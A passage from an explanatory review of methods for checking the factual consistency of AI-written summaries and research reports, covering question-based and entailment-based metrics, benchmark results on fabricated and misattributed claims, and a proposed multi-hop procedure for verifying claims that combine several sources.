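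Five of the six agents are commercial products that don't provide a structured record of their work. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed the record from what the web pages displayed and split it into individual claims and actions. They compared each claim in the final report with the documents it cited, and each claim in the notes with everything the agent had retrieved. If a cited document didn't support a claim, they searched the agent's other documents. They counted the claim as misattributed if one of those documents supported it and as fabricated if none did.

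The table gives both rates as percentages of all claims. The last column is the percentage of the user's requirements, such as "full-time" in a job search, that the agent never acted on.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Requirements ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not visible |
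| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6 | 21.4 | 28.5 |

The two kinds of unsupported claim add up to 22–23% for four of the agents, 28% for Grok and 32% for Salesforce. These rates are higher than a user would normally see, because Zhan and colleagues took 75 of the requests from older benchmarks and chose the ones on which two other agents had made the most errors.

The other 25 requests have no answer. Zhan and colleagues made them by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable question. Salesforce rejected 80% of these requests and Qwen 72%, but neither answered any of the 25 comparable questions that had an answer. Gemini rejected none of the unanswerable requests and answered 12% of the answerable ones. OpenAI's agent rejected 28% of the first group and answered 28% of the second. So an agent that often declines isn't necessarily good at telling when evidence is missing, and the same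 caution applies to Llama's result in Belem's test.

DeepHalluBench also shows what agents omit. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by content and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, even though both were about equally relevant. Agents seem to prefer information that many passages repeat, which is a problem when combining sources because a detail that changes the conclusion may appear in only one of them. The agents also drew mostly on what they had found early.

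For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that later errors seemed to build on came from the first third of the work. A program inferred these links by checking whether one claim implied another, so they are evidence only that an early error could have led to a later one.

### Checking a summary with questions

Zhan's method starts from claims. An older line of work starts from questions, like those that benchmarks such as SQuAD contain. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a version called QAGS, and FEQA appeared at about the same time. QAGS works as follows:

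1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A language model writes a question to which each of these is the answer.
3. A second model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. A program compares the two answers, using F1, and averages the results over all the questions.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an article about a rugby match between Leeds and Castleford. The model that summarized it mixed up several sentences.

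| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

In the article, Hall was sent to the sin-bin for the first time, not to Leeds. These three questions would give the summary a score of 0.33. Unlike a single word-overlap score, they also show a reader which parts are wrong.

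FEQA differs mainly in the third step. It skips answering the question from the summary, because the phrase used to generate the question is already the summary's answer. Durmus and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand and found that 94% were mostly grammatical and correct, and that the answering model behaved correctly on 78%. Some errors occurred because the model failed to recognize that the source had no answer, or found no answer when there was one. Others occurred because F1 penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, such as "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

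In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) swapped the parts of a question-answering check one at a time to find out which matter most. They scored each version by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50. The best version scored 77.5 on the validation data. Replacing the model that answers the questions lowered the score by at most two points. Replacing the model that writes them lowered it by up to ten, and requiring the answers to match exactly lowered it by nine. Discarding questions that couldn't be answered from the summary itself also helped, since those were usually badly written.

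*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model for every step. The model writes 4 to 10 questions with answers from the summary, including "how" and "why" questions that older methods rarely asked, and then answers the same questions from the source. A pair of answers counts only if their similarity is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the main tests.

### Turning the questions around

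Questions drawn from the summary can't reveal an omission, because nobody asks about what isn't there. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, therefore also draw questions from the source and test whether the summary answers them. The score is

coverage = Σ W(q) × P(q) / Σ W(q),

where P(q) is the estimated probability that the summary contains an answer to question q, and W(q) is the question's importance. A model estimates W from examples of which questions human-written summaries usually answer. Suppose the source yields three questions with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the summary answers only the first and the last. Its coverage is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67.

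This formula measures whether the summary contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this so that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" would count as the same answer, but a false answer then also counts as coverage. A full check therefore needs questions from the summary as well as questions from the source. This fits their results, in which questions from the summary correlated more with human ratings of consistency (0.47) than of relevance (0.22), while questions from the source correlated slightly more with relevance (0.38) than with consistency (0.31).

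LongSumEval scores a summary by the unweighted share of 6 to 12 questions about the source that it can answer. Three people who checked the questions found that 92% asked for key information and 98% had an answer in the source, but they judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. A summary can therefore get a perfect score while omitting important information that no question asks about. This problem is probably worse with several sources, because the same number of questions has to cover more text.

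Nguyen and colleagues also gave the failed questions back to a model and had it revise its summary. Coverage of weak patent summaries rose from 0.43 to 0.79. But the researchers used the same kind of questions to guide the revision and to measure the gain, so this is weak evidence that people would prefer the result. When they revised all the summaries of scientific papers, average consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73, so repairing omissions may introduce errors.

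### Splitting the summary into claims

The main alternative doesn't use questions. A program splits the summary into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and a model tests whether the source entails each one, meaning that someone who accepts the source would have to accept the claim too. The summary's score is the share of claims that pass, or their average score. DeepHalluBench works this way, and earlier versions of the method did the same with whole sentences.

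Fabbri and colleagues compare the two methods on a small example. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." In the question method, the question of whom the Knicks beat has one answer in the source, the Rockets, and another in the summary, the Bucks. The entailment method estimates how strongly each source sentence supports the summary and keeps the highest score. The first sentence scores 0.03 and the second 0.08, so the summary gets 0.08. Both methods correctly give the summary a low score.

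The entailment method checks a whole claim, not just the phrase a question asks for. But when it finds an error, it doesn't show what the source says instead, and it can't detect omissions unless someone also splits the source into claims. It used to be expensive, because a large model had to judge every claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a small model on artificial errors written by GPT-4 and reached about the same accuracy as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

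### Which method agrees better with people?

Fabbri and colleagues ran both methods on the same six sets of human-labeled summaries. Question checking had a balanced accuracy of 77.8, and the best entailment method had 75.7. Combining them gave 79.5, so each caught some errors that the other missed. The two-point gap between the methods is small, and the models behind both have improved greatly since then.

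The recent studies don't repeat this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compared LongSumEval only with older question-based methods. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows how well two methods agreed with human ratings of factual consistency.

| Summaries of | LongSumEval (2026) | QuestEval (2021) |
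|---|---|---|
| News, one system | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| News in a single sentence, one system | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reddit posts, 8 systems | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| News, 23 systems | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Scientific papers, 12 systems | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Government reports, 12 systems | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Patents, 6 systems | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, one system wrote all the summaries, so the method has to judge the quality of each summary. A reader with one summary needs the same judgment, and agreement on it is weak. The figures in the last four rows seem to come from ranking whole systems by their average scores, which is easier because errors on single summaries cancel out. The patent figure is the highest, but it isn't statistically significant with so few systems. LongSumEval ran on open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger one did better on most of the sets, so a stronger model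 might raise these figures.

For claim splitting, Zhan and colleagues report that their checker was right on 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark based on Wikipedia, and on 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific claims. These numbers look much better than LongSumEval's, but the task is easier because each benchmark supplies a single claim, already separated out, while a human rating of a summary covers many claims at once. Two people also labeled about 8,800 claims and actions from 20 of the agents' records, but Zhan and colleagues used these labels to refine the checker, so they aren't an independent test of it.

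Human judgment is an inconsistent standard. Wang and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.51 for ordinary news summaries and 0.34 for single-sentence ones, which use more new wording. No automatic check can agree closely with ratings that vary this much.

Automatic checks can also give different scores to summaries that mean the same thing. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation. The scores from all six checks they tested changed to some degree. MiniCheck and UniEval, which treats checking as a set of questions, were relatively stable, but both had trouble with the negations.

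### One passage for one claim

Long sources don't fit into most of these checks, so Mujahid and colleagues used a common workaround. For each sentence of the summary, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighboring sentences to each, which makes a set of short snippets. The check scores the summary sentence against every snippet separately, and the best score counts:

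score(sentence) = the highest of M(sentence, snippet 1), ..., M(sentence, snippet K),

where M is the check. The formula assumes that if a sentence is true, one snippet is enough to show it. If half of the support is in one snippet and half in another, both scores are low and so is the highest.

Checks that compare a summary with short snippets of its source may greatly underrate accurate summaries. One dataset consists of science fiction stories with summaries written by experts. Two of the checks, AlignScore and MiniCheck, give scores from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. With single source sentences as snippets, the expert summaries averaged 0.10 on AlignScore and 0.11 on MiniCheck. With two neighboring sentences added on each side, they averaged 0.24 and 0.19. The scores are probably low because a sentence that condenses a whole plot has no single place in the story that supports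 it, rather than because the experts got most of their summaries wrong. The search for snippets may also have missed some of the right places.

Mujahid and colleagues also measured how similar each summary sentence was to the source as a whole, as a rough sign that its evidence was spread out. Scores fell steadily as this similarity rose in legal judgments, and fell less in fiction. In the third dataset, where the summaries draw on several scientific papers, scores tended to rise. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that the papers repeat the same claims, so at least one of them is likely to fully support a general statement. They had no human ratings, so some of the low scores may have been correct.

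Other methods make the same assumption. Fabbri's entailment check keeps the highest score that any source sentence receives, and Belem's comparison matches each bullet point with one insight. The early question-based methods copy each answer from a single stretch of the source. *MiniCheck* is a partial exception, because its training data includes claims that combine information from several sentences.

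The assumption does the most harm when a summary sentence combines content from several source sentences, which is also where models are especially likely to be wrong. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 30% of generated summaries contained unfaithful information, especially in sentences of this kind. Even a correct one can fail the check. The clearest case is a claim that needs two sources, because neither source supports it alone.

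## Could multi-hop questions verify such a summary?

A *cross-source claim* is a statement in a summary that no single source supports but that two or more sources support together. To confirm it, a reader has to combine facts from different texts, as they would to answer a multi-hop question. A checker could therefore turn the claim into a multi-hop question, answer it from the sources, and compare the answer with the summary. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on summaries of several sources. The nearest evidence comes from multi-hop benchmarks and systems that check claims against several articles or the web.

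### How true facts make a false sentence

Suppose a model summarizes three sources about a chemical plant. Source A, a trade directory from 2022, lists firm X as the plant's operator. Source B, a news story, reports that a regulator fined firm X in 2024. Source C, a company announcement, reports that firm Y took over the plant in 2023. The summary reads, "The plant's operator was fined in 2024."

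The sources don't support this sentence. Firm Y ran the plant in 2024, and none of the three texts mentions a fine for firm Y. The sentence could still be true, since a regulator may have fined firm Y as well.

A check that compares the sentence with one source at a time finds no support, because A and C don't mention a fine and B doesn't mention the plant. It therefore rejects the sentence, and this happens to be the right result. But it would also reject the sentence if source C didn't exist, which would be wrong because A and B together would then support it.

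A check that splits the sentence into atomic facts makes the opposite mistake. It uses source A to identify the operator as firm X, which leaves two facts, that firm X runs the plant and that a regulator fined firm X in 2024. Source A supports the first and source B the second, so the sentence passes. Source C makes no difference because this kind of check keeps the best support for each fact.

Now suppose the checker asks which firm ran the plant in 2024 and whether that firm received a fine that year. The answer requires all three sources. A lists firm X as the operator in 2022, C lists firm Y from 2023, and B mentions a fine only for firm X. The answer is firm Y, with no fine on record, which doesn't match the summary.

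| Check | With sources A, B and C | With only A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each source alone | Rejects | Rejects |
| Each atomic fact, against any source | Accepts | Accepts |
| One question that joins the sources | Rejects | Accepts |
| Correct verdict | Reject | Accept |

Citations don't help here because the evidence against the sentence is in the source it doesn't cite. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written surveys of research, counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, and counts a sentence as covered if the cited sources support all of its claims. If the summary cites A and B, it gets full marks on both measures.

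### Models do make this mistake

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share a name with others on Wikipedia. Llama-2-13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. FActScore, a widely used check that reports the share of atomic facts a source supports, gave the paragraph 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact individually.

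Chiang and Lee then grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against one person's page. When people did the checking, the scores of two open models fell by 8% to 16%. These models date from 2023, and ChatGPT already did better then, so the error is probably rarer now. Checking each fact separately can still miss it, though.

Putting true events in a misleading order has the same effect. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes with the events in the wrong order. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, which actually came first. They measured how often a check scored the accurate summary above the false one, so 50% is chance. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time. The same model,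 GPT-4o-mini, did so 64.23% of the time when it compared the whole summary with the whole source.

Instead of using multi-hop questions, one could have a model read everything at once, which takes less effort. A current model would do this much better than GPT-4o-mini and might well catch the error about the plant. But the answer to a multi-hop question includes the firm and the year, so a person can see what went wrong.

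### A procedure

The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tested separately. As a whole it is a proposal.

1. **Find the claims that depend on several sources.** Compare each claim with every source alone, and set aside those that no source supports but whose parts find support in different sources. Some summarizers make this easier. The one in *Attributable by Construction* (2026) ends each sentence with markers for the groups of source claims it used, so sentences built from several documents are easy to pick out. Researchers have tested single-source checks thoroughly, but nobody has measured how well they isolate cross-source claims.
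2. **Turn each claim into a multi-hop question.** The question has to describe the bridge entity without naming it. If it asks whether a regulator fined firm X, source B is enough to answer it. *HopWeaver* (2025), a system that writes questions from pairs of documents, has a similar rule, that neither document alone can give the answer. Researchers have tested writing questions from documents and rewriting benchmark questions as claims. Going from a summary's claim to a question is untested.
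3. **Answer the question from the sources alone.** The checker should see every source, including those the summary doesn't cite. Benchmarks test this step extensively, and strong models now do well on them, but the sources behind a real summary are longer and messier.
4. **Compare the answer with the summary.** The question-based checks of the previous section already do this for single facts. A multi-hop check should also compare the bridge entity, because the summary could be right about a fine and wrong about whose it was.
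5. **Delete one cited source at a time.** If the claim holds, removing a source that it needs should leave the question without an answer. Tao and colleagues use the same kind of deletion to compute BNR on benchmark questions. Using it to verify a summary is a proposal.

In the version of the example without source C, the claim depends on both A and B, because A is needed to identify the operator and B is the only source for the fine. If the checker still accepted the claim without A, it would have relied on something other than the text. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that the sources cited for a sentence jointly support it and that each contribute something.

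Deleting uncited sources can also be useful. Removing C from the full set of three sources changes the answer from firm Y to firm X, which shows that C is the document the summary left out. But a deletion proves little if another source repeats the same fact, as news stories about one event often do. The checker then has to remove every source that contains the fact.

### Checking claims against several articles

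*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest benchmark to the third step, though it uses statements instead of questions. Crowd workers merged HotpotQA questions with their answers to make claims that need two Wikipedia articles to verify. They then lengthened some claims by replacing a name with a description from another article. For example, they replaced the racing driver "Patrick Carpentier" with "the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season". "The plant's operator" is a similar description, and a checker has to work out what it refers to before checking anything else.

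HoVer has 26,171 claims that each take two to four articles to check. Workers and programs made the unsupported ones by negating a claim, by making it more specific or more general, or by swapping a word or a name. None of these methods joins true facts that don't belong together, so HoVer tests reading across articles but doesn't quite test for that kind of error.

When BERT received the correct evidence, it judged 81.2% of the claims correctly, while people judged 90.0% of a sample of 100 correctly. BERT also got 63.7% right from the claim alone, where guessing would give 50%. More than half of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the evidence, and the rest came from clues in the wording.

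Later systems have improved on HoVer's original pipeline, which judged 73.7% of claims correctly when it had to find the evidence itself. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that represents the evidence as a growing graph. It scored 79.05% on claims that need two articles, 77.93% on three and 78.36% on four. People scored 88% on the full task. *GraphCheck* (2025) turns the claim into a graph of entities and relations, and it does best when it receives the correct evidence. A summary checker is close to that position because it already has the sources, but it still has to find the right sentences in them.

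### Do checkers connect the evidence?

A checker can reach the right verdict without combining the evidence, just as models can answer multi-hop questions without doing so. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *FactCG*. They took claims from Wikipedia that need at least two sentences of evidence and removed one sentence from each set sufficient to support a claim. A checker that accepted the claim with the full evidence should then reject it.

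The table shows how often this happened. The first column is one of the paper's two published measures divided by the other. The names in brackets are the models the checkers build on.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted with full evidence | Of those, rejected after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 18% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 71% | 34% |
| FactCG (RoBERTa) | 45% | 54% |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 70% | 38% |
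| FactCG (DeBERTa) | 76% | 45% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 78% | 37% |
| FactCG (Flan-T5) | 71% | 46% |

In every row but one, most of the accepted claims stayed accepted when part of their evidence was deleted. The exception is less impressive than it looks, because that checker accepted fewer than half of the supported claims to begin with. The DeBERTa version of FactCG is the better result because it accepted more claims than its MiniCheck counterpart and changed its verdict more often when evidence was deleted.

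To make part of FactCG's training data, Lei and colleagues used a language model to turn questions and answers from the multi-hop benchmarks HotpotQA and MuSiQue into about 14,600 claims. For HotpotQA, they made the unsupported examples by removing one link from the document, and for MuSiQue they used the unanswerable copies of its questions. On 11 sets of human-labeled claims, the best FactCG model had a balanced accuracy of 77.2, compared with 75.9 for GPT-4o. Leaving out the benchmark claims lowered the score of each of the three FactCG versions by less than a point.

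Claims that need several steps are common even when there is only one source. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the linked facts behind each supported claim in model-written news summaries, and 57% of the claims needed more than one. Nobody seems to have measured the share of claims that need more than one source, which would determine how much work the procedure involves.

### Training checkers for long texts

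Real sources are long, and there is little training data for checking claims against long texts. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) tested whether artificial claims can fill this gap. GPT-4o summarized reports, papers, meetings and stories, then wrote supported and unsupported claims from the summaries. Some claims were ordinary, while others followed a path of up to three linked facts or a chain of arguments, so a checker had to combine several parts of the document.

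The researchers trained two small open models on these claims and tested them on FinDVer, which has 700 claims about long financial reports that require evidence from different sections. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.55 before training, 0.50 to 0.58 after training on ordinary claims, and 0.52 to 0.58 after training on either kind of multi-step claim. Training on all the artificial claims mixed with human-written ones raised its F1 to 0.65. Qwen-2.5-7B started at 0.66 and fell to between 0.60 and 0.62 after training on each kind of artificial claim. GPT-4o scored 0.81 with no extra training.

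Elaraby and Maheswari conclude that claims with more structure generalize better, and some of their tests support this. But on FinDVer, where combining distant evidence matters most, the multi-step claims did no better than ordinary ones. Using a stronger model helped far more than any of the training. The documents were also single texts, so a conflict like the one between sources A and C was unlikely to arise.

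### Checking research reports

Of the texts researchers have checked in detail, AI-written research reports are the closest to a multi-source summary. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the masking study, asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims in reports on their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences in which the researchers had inserted an error, such as reversing cause and effect or merging two separate facts into a misleading claim, as happened in the plant example.

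The experts got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right when they worked alone. In each of three further rounds, they saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and they decided whether to change the label. The agents got stronger each round, and the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the tests, so the experts and the agent did better together than either did alone. The agent corrected the experts on 22.4% of the tests and misled them on 2.8%.

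These figures mostly measure how well people catch errors. At least 120 of the 143 hidden tests in the test set were unsupported claims, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 84%. We can therefore learn little from the experts' 90.9% accuracy about how often they rejected sound claims.

DeepFact's agent reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, and asks detailed questions about each one until it has enough evidence. Its accuracy on the 621 test claims was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Four older checkers that match claims with short search results scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the agent because the experts settled the labels while auditing these same two versions of the agent.

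The agent checks claims against the web as well as the sources the report cites. Huang and colleagues argue that a cited source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and source A is an example. But the procedure above tests whether the summary's own sources support a claim. A web search might find a 2024 fine for firm Y, which would confirm the sentence about the plant even though those sources never supported it.

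### If the checker already knows the answer

A model checking a summary may answer from memory instead of reading the sources. It may remember firm X as the operator, for example, if most of its training data predates the takeover. If the same model, or one with similar training, wrote the summary, the checker could repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch.

One safeguard is to ask the question first without any sources, as MuSiQue did with its single-hop questions. If the model answers "firm X", its later answers on this claim need a closer look. Another is to replace the names of the firms and the plant with invented ones in the sources and the question, as Tao and colleagues did with benchmark questions. This seems to reduce strong models' performance only slightly, judging from Brilli and Georgila's test with coded names. The renaming must be consistent, and a source that identifies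 a firm only by its address or chief executive can still reveal which firm it is.

The deletion step catches some of the remaining problems. If a checker accepts the claim with source A missing, it either memorized the operator or guessed. This matters in practice because the checkers in Lei's test still accepted many claims when the evidence was incomplete.

### If errors multiply

To check the sentence about the plant, a model must find the operator, check whether the operator changed, and look for a fine. If it gets each of these three steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time.

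A check that is 86% accurate can still give mostly false warnings when few claims are false. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 cross-source claims, 5% of them false, and the check is equally accurate on true and false claims. It would catch 43 of the 50 false claims but also wrongly flag 133 of the 950 true ones, so only 43 of its 176 warnings, or 24%, would be correct.

A claim that passes is much safer to accept, because only 7 of the 822 or so that pass are false. Failing the check is poor evidence that a claim is false.

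The warnings would improve with a more accurate check or a larger share of false claims, and the table shows both. The last column uses the share of unsupported claims that Huang and colleagues found in research reports, excluding the errors they had planted. They picked important, risky claims, so the share in a whole report is probably lower.

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy over three steps | Real warnings if 5% of claims are false | Real warnings if 27% are false |
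|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 24% | 69% |
| 98% | 94% | 46% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% | 63% | 92% |

Assuming equal accuracy is a simplification. A wrong answer about a false claim often still disagrees with the summary, so the check would probably catch more than 86% of false claims. But even if it caught all of them, the share of warnings that are real would rise only to 27%, because the many true claims would still trigger false alarms.

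Measured figures for DeepFact's agent give a similar result. The GPT-4.1 version wrongly rejected about 12% of the supported claims, and its published scores imply that it caught between 75% and 80% of the unsupported ones. If 5% of claims were unsupported, about a quarter of its warnings would be correct, compared with about a third for the GPT-5 version.

Errors may not be independent in practice. On HoVer, people judged 92.6% of two-article claims correctly, 88.4% of three-article claims and 87.2% of four-article claims. This is close to what independent errors would give, though the sample was small. BERT's accuracy did not decline steadily as the number of articles rose, which could mean that its errors didn't multiply or that it wasn't following the steps.

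Checking each step as the model goes can stop an early mistake from affecting later steps. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had a second model compare every step with the passages and the previous steps, and send back corrections before the first model continued. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points across three multi-hop benchmarks.

Correct steps can still lead to a wrong answer. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people examine 2,598 answers that three open models gave to questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In 145 of them, the evidence supported every step, but the steps didn't answer the question or didn't lead to the answer given. When asked which film's director was born first, one model established that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but answered *Please Give*.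 A checker could make a similar mistake with the plant by correctly finding the operator in 2022 when the question is about 2024.

When Chu and colleagues set standard evidence checks to pass at least 95% of the sound answers, the checks caught at most 11.0% of these 145 cases. A separate judge that compared the steps only with the question caught two-thirds of the cases in which the model had pursued the wrong target. The procedure would need a judge like this as well as the check of each step.

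False alarms are also less of a problem if a person reviews the warnings. In the example, the warning would name firm Y and source C, and a reader could check it in a minute. The DeepFact experts worked similarly, and they were far better at judging an agent's evidence than at finding errors unaided.

### If the summary leaves something out

Multi-hop questions drawn from a summary, like single-fact questions, don't detect information the summary leaves out. The summary of the three sources never mentions the takeover, and the check catches this only because the omission led to a false sentence. If the summary had described only the plant, leaving out both the fine and the takeover, every claim would have passed.

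The remedy is also the same: write questions from the sources as well as from the summary. One multi-hop question could be "Who took over the plant that firm X ran in 2022?" A reader can find the answer, firm Y, by combining sources A and C, but not from the summary.

The difficulty is choosing the questions. Ten sources make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most combinations have no connection worth asking about. *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes questions across pairs of scientific papers. About 70% of the questions its early filters rejected either relied on a weak link between the papers or didn't need both of them.

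Even a question that needs two sources may be about something no reader wants to know. Importance weights like those of Scialom and colleagues might also work for connections between sources, but a model would need to learn them from good multi-source summaries in which the cross-source claims are already marked.
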